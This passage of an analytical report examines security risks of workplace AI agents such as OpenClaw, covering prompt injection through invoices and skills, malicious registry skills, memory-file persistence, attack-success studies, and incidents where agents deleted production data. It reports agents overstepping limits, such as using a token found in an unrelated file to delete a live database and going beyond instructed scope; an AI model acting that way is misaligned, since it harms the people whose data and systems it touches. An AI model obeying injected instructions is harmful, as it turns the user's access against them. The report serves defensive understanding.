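Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler held one authority from the customer who ran it and another from Tymshare, and it could not specify which one it was using for each file. Making the compiler refuse the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and making it refuse the whole directory could have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

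An agent can fail in the same way when several people give it instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent uses its own permission to carry out a user's request involving a resource the user is not permitted to access. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks to see everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, shows him. Teammates who had no right to draft payments but did so through the analyst's Telegram chat would be using her agent in the same way.

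The person behind the request may not even have an account. Surapani and colleagues trace a case much like the analyst's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can identify the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call. Text like this, which an agent treats as an instruction, is known as a prompt injection.

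This form of the problem is harder to fix than Tymshare's. A compiler's code and the file name a customer types are separate, so a programmer can give each a different authority. A language model receives the analyst's instruction and the supplier's invoice as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. For that reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that developers can mitigate the classic flaw but may never fully mitigate this one, and should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do.

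### Nine ways out

The analyst's agent can read private data in her mail, the shared drive and the finance system. It can send information out by mail, in web requests and through the chat service. Data from any of these three sources can leave by any of the three routes, so there are nine possible paths, and an ordinary mistake could leak private data through any of them.

| Private source | Sent mail | Web request | Chat message |
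|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Forwards a confidential thread to a supplier | Copies a line from a private message into a search engine | Quotes a salary discussion in a chat that a teammate can read |
| Shared drive | Attaches the wrong price list | Uploads a spreadsheet to a free file converter | Posts a draft budget in place of a purchase order |
| Finance system | Sends one supplier another's bank details | Enters an account number on an outside lookup page | Lists every overdue payment |

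Only one of the nine paths, from mail to sent mail, stays within a single application. The mail administrator could in principle have considered it when deciding what outside programs may do. The other eight start in one system and end in another. The drive's administrator decides who can open which folder, and the finance administrator decides who can read supplier records. Neither has any reason to ask whether the same program can also post to Telegram, which nobody at the company administers. Even if each administrator carefully reviewed and approved the agent's access to their own system, none would have reviewed the agent's combined permissions.

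Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. Surapani and colleagues describe the same gap with an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A rule that checks each step separately would allow both, so a useful check would have to consider the sequence.

The number of paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of outlets, so it grows quickly. Connecting the personnel system would take the analyst one more click and add three paths. The figure of nine also excludes the model provider, which routinely receives whatever the tools return. Counting the provider as a fourth outlet raises the original nine to twelve. These figures count possible paths, not how often data leaves through them.

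Combining sources can also disclose something that no single source contains. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old attack on statistical databases, in which someone asks a series of individually harmless questions and works out a protected figure from the answers. An agent with access to the analyst's mail, the payment schedule and the draft budget might infer that the company is about to drop a supplier, and reveal this in a message to that supplier. The usual database defences, such as adding random noise to the answers, are hard to apply to an agent that combines many kinds of documents.

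### Is this just poor access management?

The analyst could leak data along all nine paths by hand, and so could a script with her tokens. This supports the objection in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit, and that companies were granting people and programs too much access long before language models existed.

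Much of this is correct. If the analyst replaced her agent with a script that used the same tokens, the firewall, the login system and the finance role's permissions would apply to it in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the individual security principles in their review is new. Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents and concluded that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, although some of what these agents do remains insecure by design. If a company had already reduced the analyst's access, her agent would pose less risk.

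A script and an agent with the same permissions carry different risks. A script follows steps set by its author, whereas an agent, as Zhou and Zhang explain, assembles its sequence of actions while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside content. A supplier can't normally make a payment macro search the shared drive by rewording an invoice, but might be able to make an agent do so. Even an installed skill doesn't fully determine what an agent will do, because, as Pirch and colleagues note, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

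An access review has to cover more for an agent than for a script. A script usually needs only a small part of what its token allows. A token that could send any file to anyone is too broad, but tolerable if the code only ever sends a weekly report to the finance director. A reviewer cannot assume an agent's behaviour will be that limited, and has to treat everything its permissions allow as something it might do.

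Agents work faster than people, though slower than scripts because they have to wait for a model at every step. The company gave the analyst broad access on the assumption that she would work at human pace and might hesitate before doing something odd. An agent can make dozens of varied decisions within minutes, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such processes can outpace human monitoring.

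Agents have also become easier to build, which is a larger change. Few accounts departments had someone who could write a program to read invoices in any layout, and that shortage limited the number of programs with too much access. Building an agent now takes little skill, and the parts are plentiful. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share designed to take actions. A published tool isn't necessarily used, but an employee with a particular task in mind will probably find one that fits.

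The permissions problem is therefore old, and the objection correctly explains why the controls let the agent through. But tidier permissions are not enough, because they restrict what the agent can reach without determining what it will do there.

### What zero trust fixes

Zero trust gives requests no advantage for coming from inside the network. "Zero Trust Architecture" (Rose et al.) assumes that an attacker is already on the network, so the organisation keeps checking the account and the device as requests arrive.

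This would help in several versions of the analyst's story. If she had copied her tokens to a rented server, a mail service that accepted requests only from registered devices could have refused the server's requests. If an intruder took over her agent, he could not move from the finance system to the personnel database, because her account has no access to that database. Limiting her account to the access it needs would also reduce the number of private sources the agent could draw on and the number of ways data could get out.

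The agent the analyst built passes these checks because it runs on a registered company laptop, under a genuine account, and requests records that the account may read. SecurityWeek notes that under zero trust, an insider with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow. The agent has the same access, whether or not anyone means harm.

Checking every request more strictly would not solve this, because the checks lack the necessary information. Surapani and colleagues compare six places where an organisation could put a check, from just beside the model to the service that holds the data. A check near the model can use information about the task, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Zero trust relies mainly on checks near the data, which are hard to avoid but have little information about the task. The finance system receives a token, a supplier number and the amount,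 €3,180. It doesn't receive the analyst's instruction or the text of the invoice, so it can't compare the payment with either.

Engineers have developed standards that could supply some of the missing information. These include tokens that record who delegated authority to whom, and tokens that can lose permissions but never gain them as one program passes them to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes each of these standards as mature and says the open question is whether they can work together to govern agents that nobody fully trusts. The standards also require someone to give the agent its own identity. The analyst never did, so the finance system would still record the agent's request as a routine one from a member of the accounts department.

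## How can an outsider take control of an employee's agent?

If an outsider got the analyst's agent to draft a payment, the finance system would also record it as routine work by the accounts department. He wouldn't need her password, because the agent already holds her access tokens. To take control of the agent, he could put instructions in text it will read, publish a skill for her to install, send commands through an interface she has left exposed, or exploit a flaw in the framework's code.

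### Text that the agent reads

Prompt injection requires the least from an attacker. Suppose an invoice contains a line in tiny white type telling any AI assistant to forward the past month's supplier mail to an outside address. The analyst would never notice the line, but her agent extracts all the text from the attachment. Processors guard against a similar problem by marking areas of memory as data and refusing to execute anything in them. Pirch and colleagues describe research on prompt injection as an attempt to give language models the same protection, and say that no widely adopted solution exists yet. McKerchar, chief information security officer of the security firm Sophos, is unsure whether anyone can solve the problem (*The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*).

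The attacker has to control something that the agent is likely to read (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*). This is easy in an accounts department, whose mailbox exists to receive documents from outside. Other sources include web pages and the results that tools return (for the latter, see Xu and Chen, 2026, *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes security notices about sources that are easy to overlook: Slack channel details, error-log headers, link names and folder names. OpenClaw had passed all of these to the model without accounting for the possibility that someone had written them to look like instructions.

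If the injection works, the attacker can use whatever the agent can use. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project report that arrives by email with a fake system notice inside. When the researchers asked OpenClaw only to summarise such a report, some models followed the notice's instructions to collect the computer's environment variables (settings that often include keys) and upload them. The test setup intercepted requests to outside servers, so nothing leaked.

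An attacker who sends such a message usually doesn't know whether an agent reads the mailbox or what tools the agent has. But email is almost free, so he can send the same message to thousands of companies. Shared feeds make this even easier. Microsoft notes that one malicious post on Moltbook, a site where agents post and read messages, could reach every agent that checks the site on a schedule.

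### Malicious skills

The analyst installed a skill from someone she had never heard of. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same authority as the owner's instructions, and it installed skills from the registry without checking a signature that would show who made them or whether anyone had altered them. An attacker therefore only has to get someone to install his skill. Microsoft warns that in permissive setups the agent may install it without asking anyone.

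Attackers noticed this within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The security firm classed 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (2026) covered the findings on 3 February 2026.

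Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install another program first. That program was an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, browser data and keys. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one skill that was advertised as fetching share prices from Yahoo Finance but did not. The agent passed the installation notice on to its owner, who was likely to trust it, and the owner ran the program. OpenClaw's checks on commands were not triggered because the agent hadn't run anything.

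Many of the skills targeted cryptocurrency traders, but 17 claimed to connect to Google's mail, calendar and documents, which an office worker might well want. A few were harder to spot. Two skills for a betting market performed real searches while opening a connection to the attacker, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to about 8%. The security firm Bitdefender had found that around 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. These figures cover the skills available, and don't show how many people installed a malicious one or how many did so at work. Koi sells software that checks skills, but it isn't the only source reporting malicious ones. Pirch and colleagues cite a separate report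 of hundreds of them by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that were still available:

- Two delivered infostealers to Macs, using much the same false prerequisite as the January and February skills.
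- One hid its malware in a text file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another firm, JFrog, had exposed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that he could profit from the launch of a new token.

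ClawHub deleted all five and announced further screening with Nvidia in June. Five is a small number for a registry of that size, but Unit 42 doesn't present its work as a full audit, so the figure can't be compared with Koi's. Unit 42 also isn't entirely independent of Koi, because it is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now lists Koi's software among its own products.

The last two skills are harder for scanners to catch because the harm lay in their instructions to the agent. The financial adviser also fetched its product list from the publisher's server every time someone used it, so the publisher could change the recommendations after any review without changing the skill itself.

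### Interfaces left reachable

OpenClaw's gateway receives messages from chat services, checks whether the sender may give orders, and passes the orders on. It also serves the control page that the analyst opened in her browser. Anyone who can give the gateway orders controls the agent. To do so, an attacker must be able to reach the gateway and get past its check on the sender, if there is one.

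The most obvious mistake is to leave the control page open to the internet. Scanners count the installations whose owners have done this. Strangers can't reach the analyst's page because her laptop is behind the office firewall, but they can message her Telegram bot, so the gateway has to distinguish her messages from theirs.

Early versions of OpenClaw checked senders' identities badly. Telegram gives every account a permanent number and lets its owner choose a user name, which the owner can later give up. OpenClaw accepted either as proof of identity. If the analyst had approved a colleague by user name and he later dropped that name, whoever claimed it next could have given orders to her agent. On the chat program Nextcloud Talk, a user could pass as an approved person by copying that person's display name. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 security notices of this kind across different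 chat services. The error recurred because the developers had written each connection separately. They had also written an automatic test to confirm that OpenClaw accepted Telegram user names. When they fixed the flaw by accepting only the number, they changed the test to confirm that user names were rejected.

An attacker may be able to steal a gateway's token even if he can't reach the gateway. Another OpenClaw flaw, which its developers have since patched, let a tool request name the server that the agent should treat as its gateway. The agent would then connect to that server and send its token. An attacker who managed to inject such a request could have named his own server and received the token there, and the firewall would have handled the connection as ordinary outgoing traffic.

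### Flaws in the framework's code

Frameworks also contain ordinary programming errors. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, each describing a security flaw. They sorted the advisories by where the flaw lies in the program and by the stage of an attack at which someone could use it.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
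|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text sent to the model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

An attack has six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Suwansathit and colleagues added context manipulation, in which the attacker changes the information or instructions the model acts on. This stage requires no code, and the agent's next tool request appears legitimate at every later check.

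An owner can restrict an OpenClaw agent to a list of approved commands. OpenClaw enforced this by checking the text of each command, but the same command can be written in many ways, for example by splitting it across lines or abbreviating an option. Researchers kept finding forms that the check misread, and patching one form did not fix the others.

An attacker can also combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three, each rated moderate or high, that together let someone who has not logged in go from a single tool request to running code on the host computer. They blame a design in which trust decisions are made separately in each part of OpenClaw, so repairing one part leaves the others unchanged.

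The total of 470 advisories doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than other frameworks, because it became famous very quickly and researchers went looking for flaws. The counts are also a poor measure of the risk from prompt injection. Only 11 advisories concern the text sent to the model, probably because an advisory describes something a developer can fix, and a patch to OpenClaw can't fix the model's tendency to follow instructions. The close reading of patches mostly covers the advisories from February, including 35 of the 119 for chat services.

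An attacker can exploit a flaw of this kind only if the employee's copy of the program still contains it and the attacker can reach the faulty part. Companies usually learn about flaws from the public list of CVE numbers, which identify known vulnerabilities. Pirch and colleagues counted just over 100 CVE numbers for OpenClaw in late April, five of them critical, so most of the 470 advisories apparently had none, and a security team that relied on CVE numbers would have missed them.

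### Microsoft's five steps

In February 2026 Microsoft described how an attacker could use one malicious skill to gain lasting control of an agent. It presented this as a plausible scenario, not a real incident.

1. **Distribution.** The attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub and promotes it in online communities, or waits for people to find it by searching.
2. **Installation.** A user or the agent itself installs the skill because it seems to suit a task.
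3. **Access to stored state.** The skill reads the agent's tokens, settings and past conversations. It may also reach the files that tell the agent what to do in future.
4. **Reuse of privileges.** The attacker uses the tokens to send ordinary requests to the company's services.
5. **Persistence.** He changes the configuration so that he keeps his access. He might add an OAuth grant, schedule a task, alter an existing one or mark a tool as permanently approved.

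Koi and Unit 42 found real examples of the early steps. Attackers published such skills, and some of the skills stole keys. Microsoft doesn't cite a company where an attacker completed all five steps.

In the analyst's case, the attacker could have written the skill for her finance system. It would have found her mail token, her finance token and a month of notes about suppliers. The attacker could then read her mail from his own computer if the mail service accepted the token from there. The agent would keep drafting payments as usual, so she would have no reason to suspect anything.

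### Why removing the skill may not be enough

If the analyst hears that the skill is malicious and deletes it, the tokens the attacker copied still work until someone cancels them. Cancelling her original tokens also won't remove any OAuth grant of his own that the attacker has added.

An attack can also survive in the agent's memory. If an attacker gets a line into the long-term memory file telling the agent to copy new supplier records to an outside address, the model will keep receiving that line in later sessions, even if the invoice or skill that put it there is gone. The line looks like something the analyst asked the agent to remember.

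Malicious text can get into an agent's memory file in several ways. Injected text can lead the model to save a note. Pirch and colleagues also warn that malicious text may end up in the summary when an agent shortens a long conversation to save space, a process called compaction. OpenClaw's "dreaming" process, which leaves out untrusted material, should help in both cases, but not if a skill's code writes to the file directly. Pirch and colleagues tested a skill whose script overwrote the memory file, and it worked on three of their four agents. The fourth offered no way to run the test.

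Jin and colleagues note that this kind of attack depends on shared state or weak separation between sessions. The analyst's agent uses the same memory for all her tasks, so a line that arrived with an invoice can affect what the agent does with her calendar. If several colleagues share an agent, text that one of them lets in can affect the others.

A scheduled task can also outlast the original attack, and it runs without anyone opening the agent. Unit 42 reports that some early malicious skills posed as automatic updaters and registered a scheduled task on the computer, which kept the attacker's connection alive even after the user had removed the skill. On the analyst's laptop, it would exist alongside the legitimate task that starts OpenClaw. Microsoft therefore advises anyone who runs OpenClaw to expect to rebuild it from scratch, rather than rely on finding every change.

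### How often attacks succeeded in tests

Two studies from 2026 tested attacks on several agents under controlled conditions. Both show what an agent will do once an attacker can give it instructions, but contain less information about how an attacker gains that ability.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents: OpenClaw version 2026.4.15; IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. They restored each machine to a clean copy before every test. They monitored the operating system to see whether an attack had worked, instead of relying on what the agent reported. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

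When the agents ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.5, all 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and 7 each against IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. All four agents disclosed one user's secrets to another and, on request, sent messages to strangers.

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker could already message the agent. The other five began with a malicious skill. OpenClaw's developers state in their documentation that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, so some of these results show behaviour they have accepted. A department that adds colleagues to the chat without reading the documentation may not realise that it is giving them this authority.

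*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it, using 205 test cases in 13 categories, from gathering information about a network to destroying files.

| Agent | Provider | Successful attacks, of 205 | Gathering information | Stealing credentials | Sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
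| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 (16%) | 50% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | Open source | 40 (20%) | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 (30%) | 50% | 21% | 13% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 84 (41%) | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 102 (50%) | 93% | 57% | 13% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 113 (55%) | 100% | 86% | 80% |

The totals make the agents look easier to hijack than they are. Most test cases gave the agent a harmful instruction directly, but a real attacker would often have to hide it in a document. Many of the actions counted as successes were also harmless in themselves, such as listing a computer's network connections, which support staff do every day. QClaw's results for credentials and outgoing data are much more worrying, because most of those requests have no obvious innocent purpose.

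Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent is substantially riskier than its model alone. This is plausible, since a model without tools can't delete a file, but their results tables contain scores only for agents, so they don't show how much riskier. The tables better support a related claim, that the framework matters as well as the model. With the same model, Kimi-K2.5, 50 of the 205 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 succeeded against KimiClaw. In the tests on moving from one computer to another, the success rates were 8% for OpenClaw and 67% for KimiClaw.

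These scores are for older versions of the agents. OpenClaw 2.0 came out more than four months after the version that Pirch and colleagues tested. They had reported the weaknesses to the developers of all four agents. OpenClaw's developers have patched the user-name and gateway flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues describe. Someone would have to repeat the 16 attacks on version 2.0 to learn how many still work. OpenClaw still runs commands without asking for approval when it has a single trusted user, which helped the attacks on the earlier version.

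### Have stronger models reduced prompt injection?

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on which model the agent uses. Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six different models and no added defences. The share of attacks that failed ranged from 17% with the weakest model to 83% with the strongest. The agents did worst in scenarios where they had to stay inside a permitted folder, with only 17% of those attacks failing on average.

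Pirch and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenClaw with other models. All 16 attacks had worked with Qwen3.5, while 11 worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 with GPT-5.5. The attack on the memory file failed with GPT-5.5. This is an improvement, but the researchers had not adapted their attacks to each model, partly to save money. In one test on IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret until the researchers added a simple prompt injection. They suspect that a more careful attacker could get further with GPT-5.5 too.

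A more capable model isn't always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini model. The choice of model hardly mattered on IronClaw, where seven attacks succeeded against each of three models and six against GPT-5.5. Attackers are also improving. Xu and Chen cite PISmith, a method that uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to find stronger injections.

None of these studies measures prompt injection by itself. Shan and colleagues include it as one of six categories, and the other two teams mostly gave the agent orders directly. All three teams ran their tests in the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The results suggest only that by spring 2026 the best models resisted many but not all of the attacks that worked on weaker ones.

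Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a model resists 99 of every 100 injected messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy. But an attacker can vary the wording and try again each morning, when the analyst's agent opens new mail.

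Her employer has no say in which model reads that mail. She pays for the model herself from twenty dollars of credit, so she has a reason to choose a cheap one.

### Are unapproved agents easier to hijack?

None of these studies compared approved agents with unapproved ones, so any difference in risk has to be inferred from how the attacks work. Approval does little to stop a model from following an instruction hidden in an invoice. An approved agent may be a better target, because it often has access to more systems and more people can write to it. A large company's product is not necessarily safer either. Tencent's QClaw fell to far more attacks than OpenClaw, although it used a different model. McKerchar thinks even organisations with deep AI and security experience would struggle to make OpenClaw safe without losing what makes it useful.

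Approval should make more difference to the other kinds of attack, because a competent administrator can do something about them, most clearly by installing updates. The 470 advisories arrived over 75 days, or about six a day. Microsoft points out that the provider updates the software on a managed platform, whereas a company that runs an agent itself has to look after the computer, the add-ons and the stored data. If the company doesn't know that the agent exists, all of this falls to the analyst, on top of processing invoices. Someone who installed OpenClaw in January 2026 and never updated it would still have an agent that accepts instructions from anyone with the right Telegram user name.

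Default settings matter too. Pirch and colleagues mostly kept the recommended defaults because they expected typical users to do the same, and they argue that choosing stricter settings takes expert knowledge. They made an exception for Nanobot by turning on its sandbox, which is off by default, as its documentation advises. All five attacks that tried to reach protected parts of the system then failed. The same five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. The two programs differ in other ways, so the sandbox may not fully explain the difference in results, but an employee in a hurry is unlikely to turn one on.

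An attacker can probably also keep control of an agent for longer if nobody is monitoring it. Microsoft tells security teams to look for unfamiliar skills, new OAuth grants with broad permissions and unexplained changes to an agent's saved instructions. The analyst's company could check for all of these on her laptop and in its mail service, but it has no reason to start with her. Only she would recognise a line in the memory file that she didn't write.

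## What damage have agents done to systems and data with no attacker involved?

Agents can destroy data without an attacker hijacking them. Most documented cases involve coding agents, which write and run software for developers. Users had chosen these agents openly, so the cases are better evidence of what agents do with broad access than of what happens when a company doesn't know it has an agent.

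### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product that PocketOS was using with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

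The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. The volume held the live database and, according to Crane, its backups.

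PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the request but differs on the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says this token covered the whole account but lists narrower kinds, including one that works only in a single environment. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. He also writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that it recovered the database with all its data. *'Rogue' AI agent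 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that Crane was saying the same by 30 April. Accounts that say PocketOS permanently lost three months of bookings are therefore out of date.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website. Railway extended the delay to the API after the PocketOS deletion, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility.

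Crane emphasised the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken, which it wrote when he asked for an explanation. The list is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible answer that may not match what led to the deletion. The deletion request and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

### The AWS outage

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources,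 who said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also disputes the scale, saying that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places that region in China.

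Both accounts could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the engineer's role may have allowed it to. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but broad access doesn't explain why a repair job turned into a deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame permissions. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests it wanted a second person involved as well as narrower permissions.

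### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the post, which is no longer on Reddit.

A developer was using an AI agent to repair software for analysing historical stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechRadar's reporting, he told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last required the agent to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", which contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like a folder in Windows but points to a folder elsewhere, in this case to the developer's live files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the junctions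 and deleted about 55,550 files instead of the roughly 7,300 it should have deleted. It needed no token because it ran with the developer's own access to his computer.

The developer used Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, but the agent had deleted those too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised him for having no remote backup. The details are plausible and specific, but they all come from one person's deleted post.

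### A television series

The fourth case was probably not an agent accident. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the first day and repeated Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work had been lost.

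*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found that human error deleted the edit, a backup failed and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the show has to be recut and will start in 2027. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its programme director made the denial under her own name.

| Case | Was the agent approved? | Access it used | Missing safeguard | Recovery | Dispute |
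|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes | A token created for web domains | A delay or confirmation for deletions through the API | An old copy first, then all the data | How narrow Railway's tokens could be |
| AWS | Yes, it was Amazon's own product | An engineer's role with excess permissions | Peer review of access to production | Service returned after a reported 13 hours | Whether the agent or the role was at fault |
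| 48,000 files | Used openly by the developer | The developer's own login | A remote backup | Git history lost | None, but there is only one witness |
| Television series | No agent, according to TV4 | Unknown | A working backup | Recut from raw footage | Unnamed sources blamed an agent |

### How these accidents happen

Four things go wrong repeatedly, and the evidence for them extends beyond the three agent cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm. The rest were attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or flaws with no known victim.

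Agents often read a task too broadly. Zhong and colleagues found 50 reports in which the agent understood the task but went beyond it, and 76 in which it pursued a different goal altogether. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that they asked the coding agent Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project folder and lost 700 gigabytes from across the laptop's drive. Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably prevent this. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 38 of the reports, and in 28 the instruction was no longer in the text sent to the model because the agent had shortened a long session.

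Agents also use credentials for purposes that nobody intended. PocketOS thought of its token as one for managing domains, but Railway's API accepted it for any action in the account. Leaving a powerful token in a forgotten file was always bad practice, but it is more dangerous when an agent searches the disk for anything that will let it finish a task.

A third mechanism is confusion between test and live systems. People often separate the two only by name, while the same token or disk reaches both. The PocketOS agent's explanation, which may not be reliable, was that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Similarly, the 614 junctions connected a test folder to live files. In August 2026, an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory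 during routine backup*. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved harm outside the project folder.

An agent can often reach the backups with the same access it used to destroy the originals. This was true of the backups on PocketOS's volume and of the developer's Git history. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user had recovered the data, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

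In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had switched off the approval prompts that should catch many of these mistakes, usually to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt appeared but didn't help, because it showed the command but not which files it would change.

### Cyera's 188 cases

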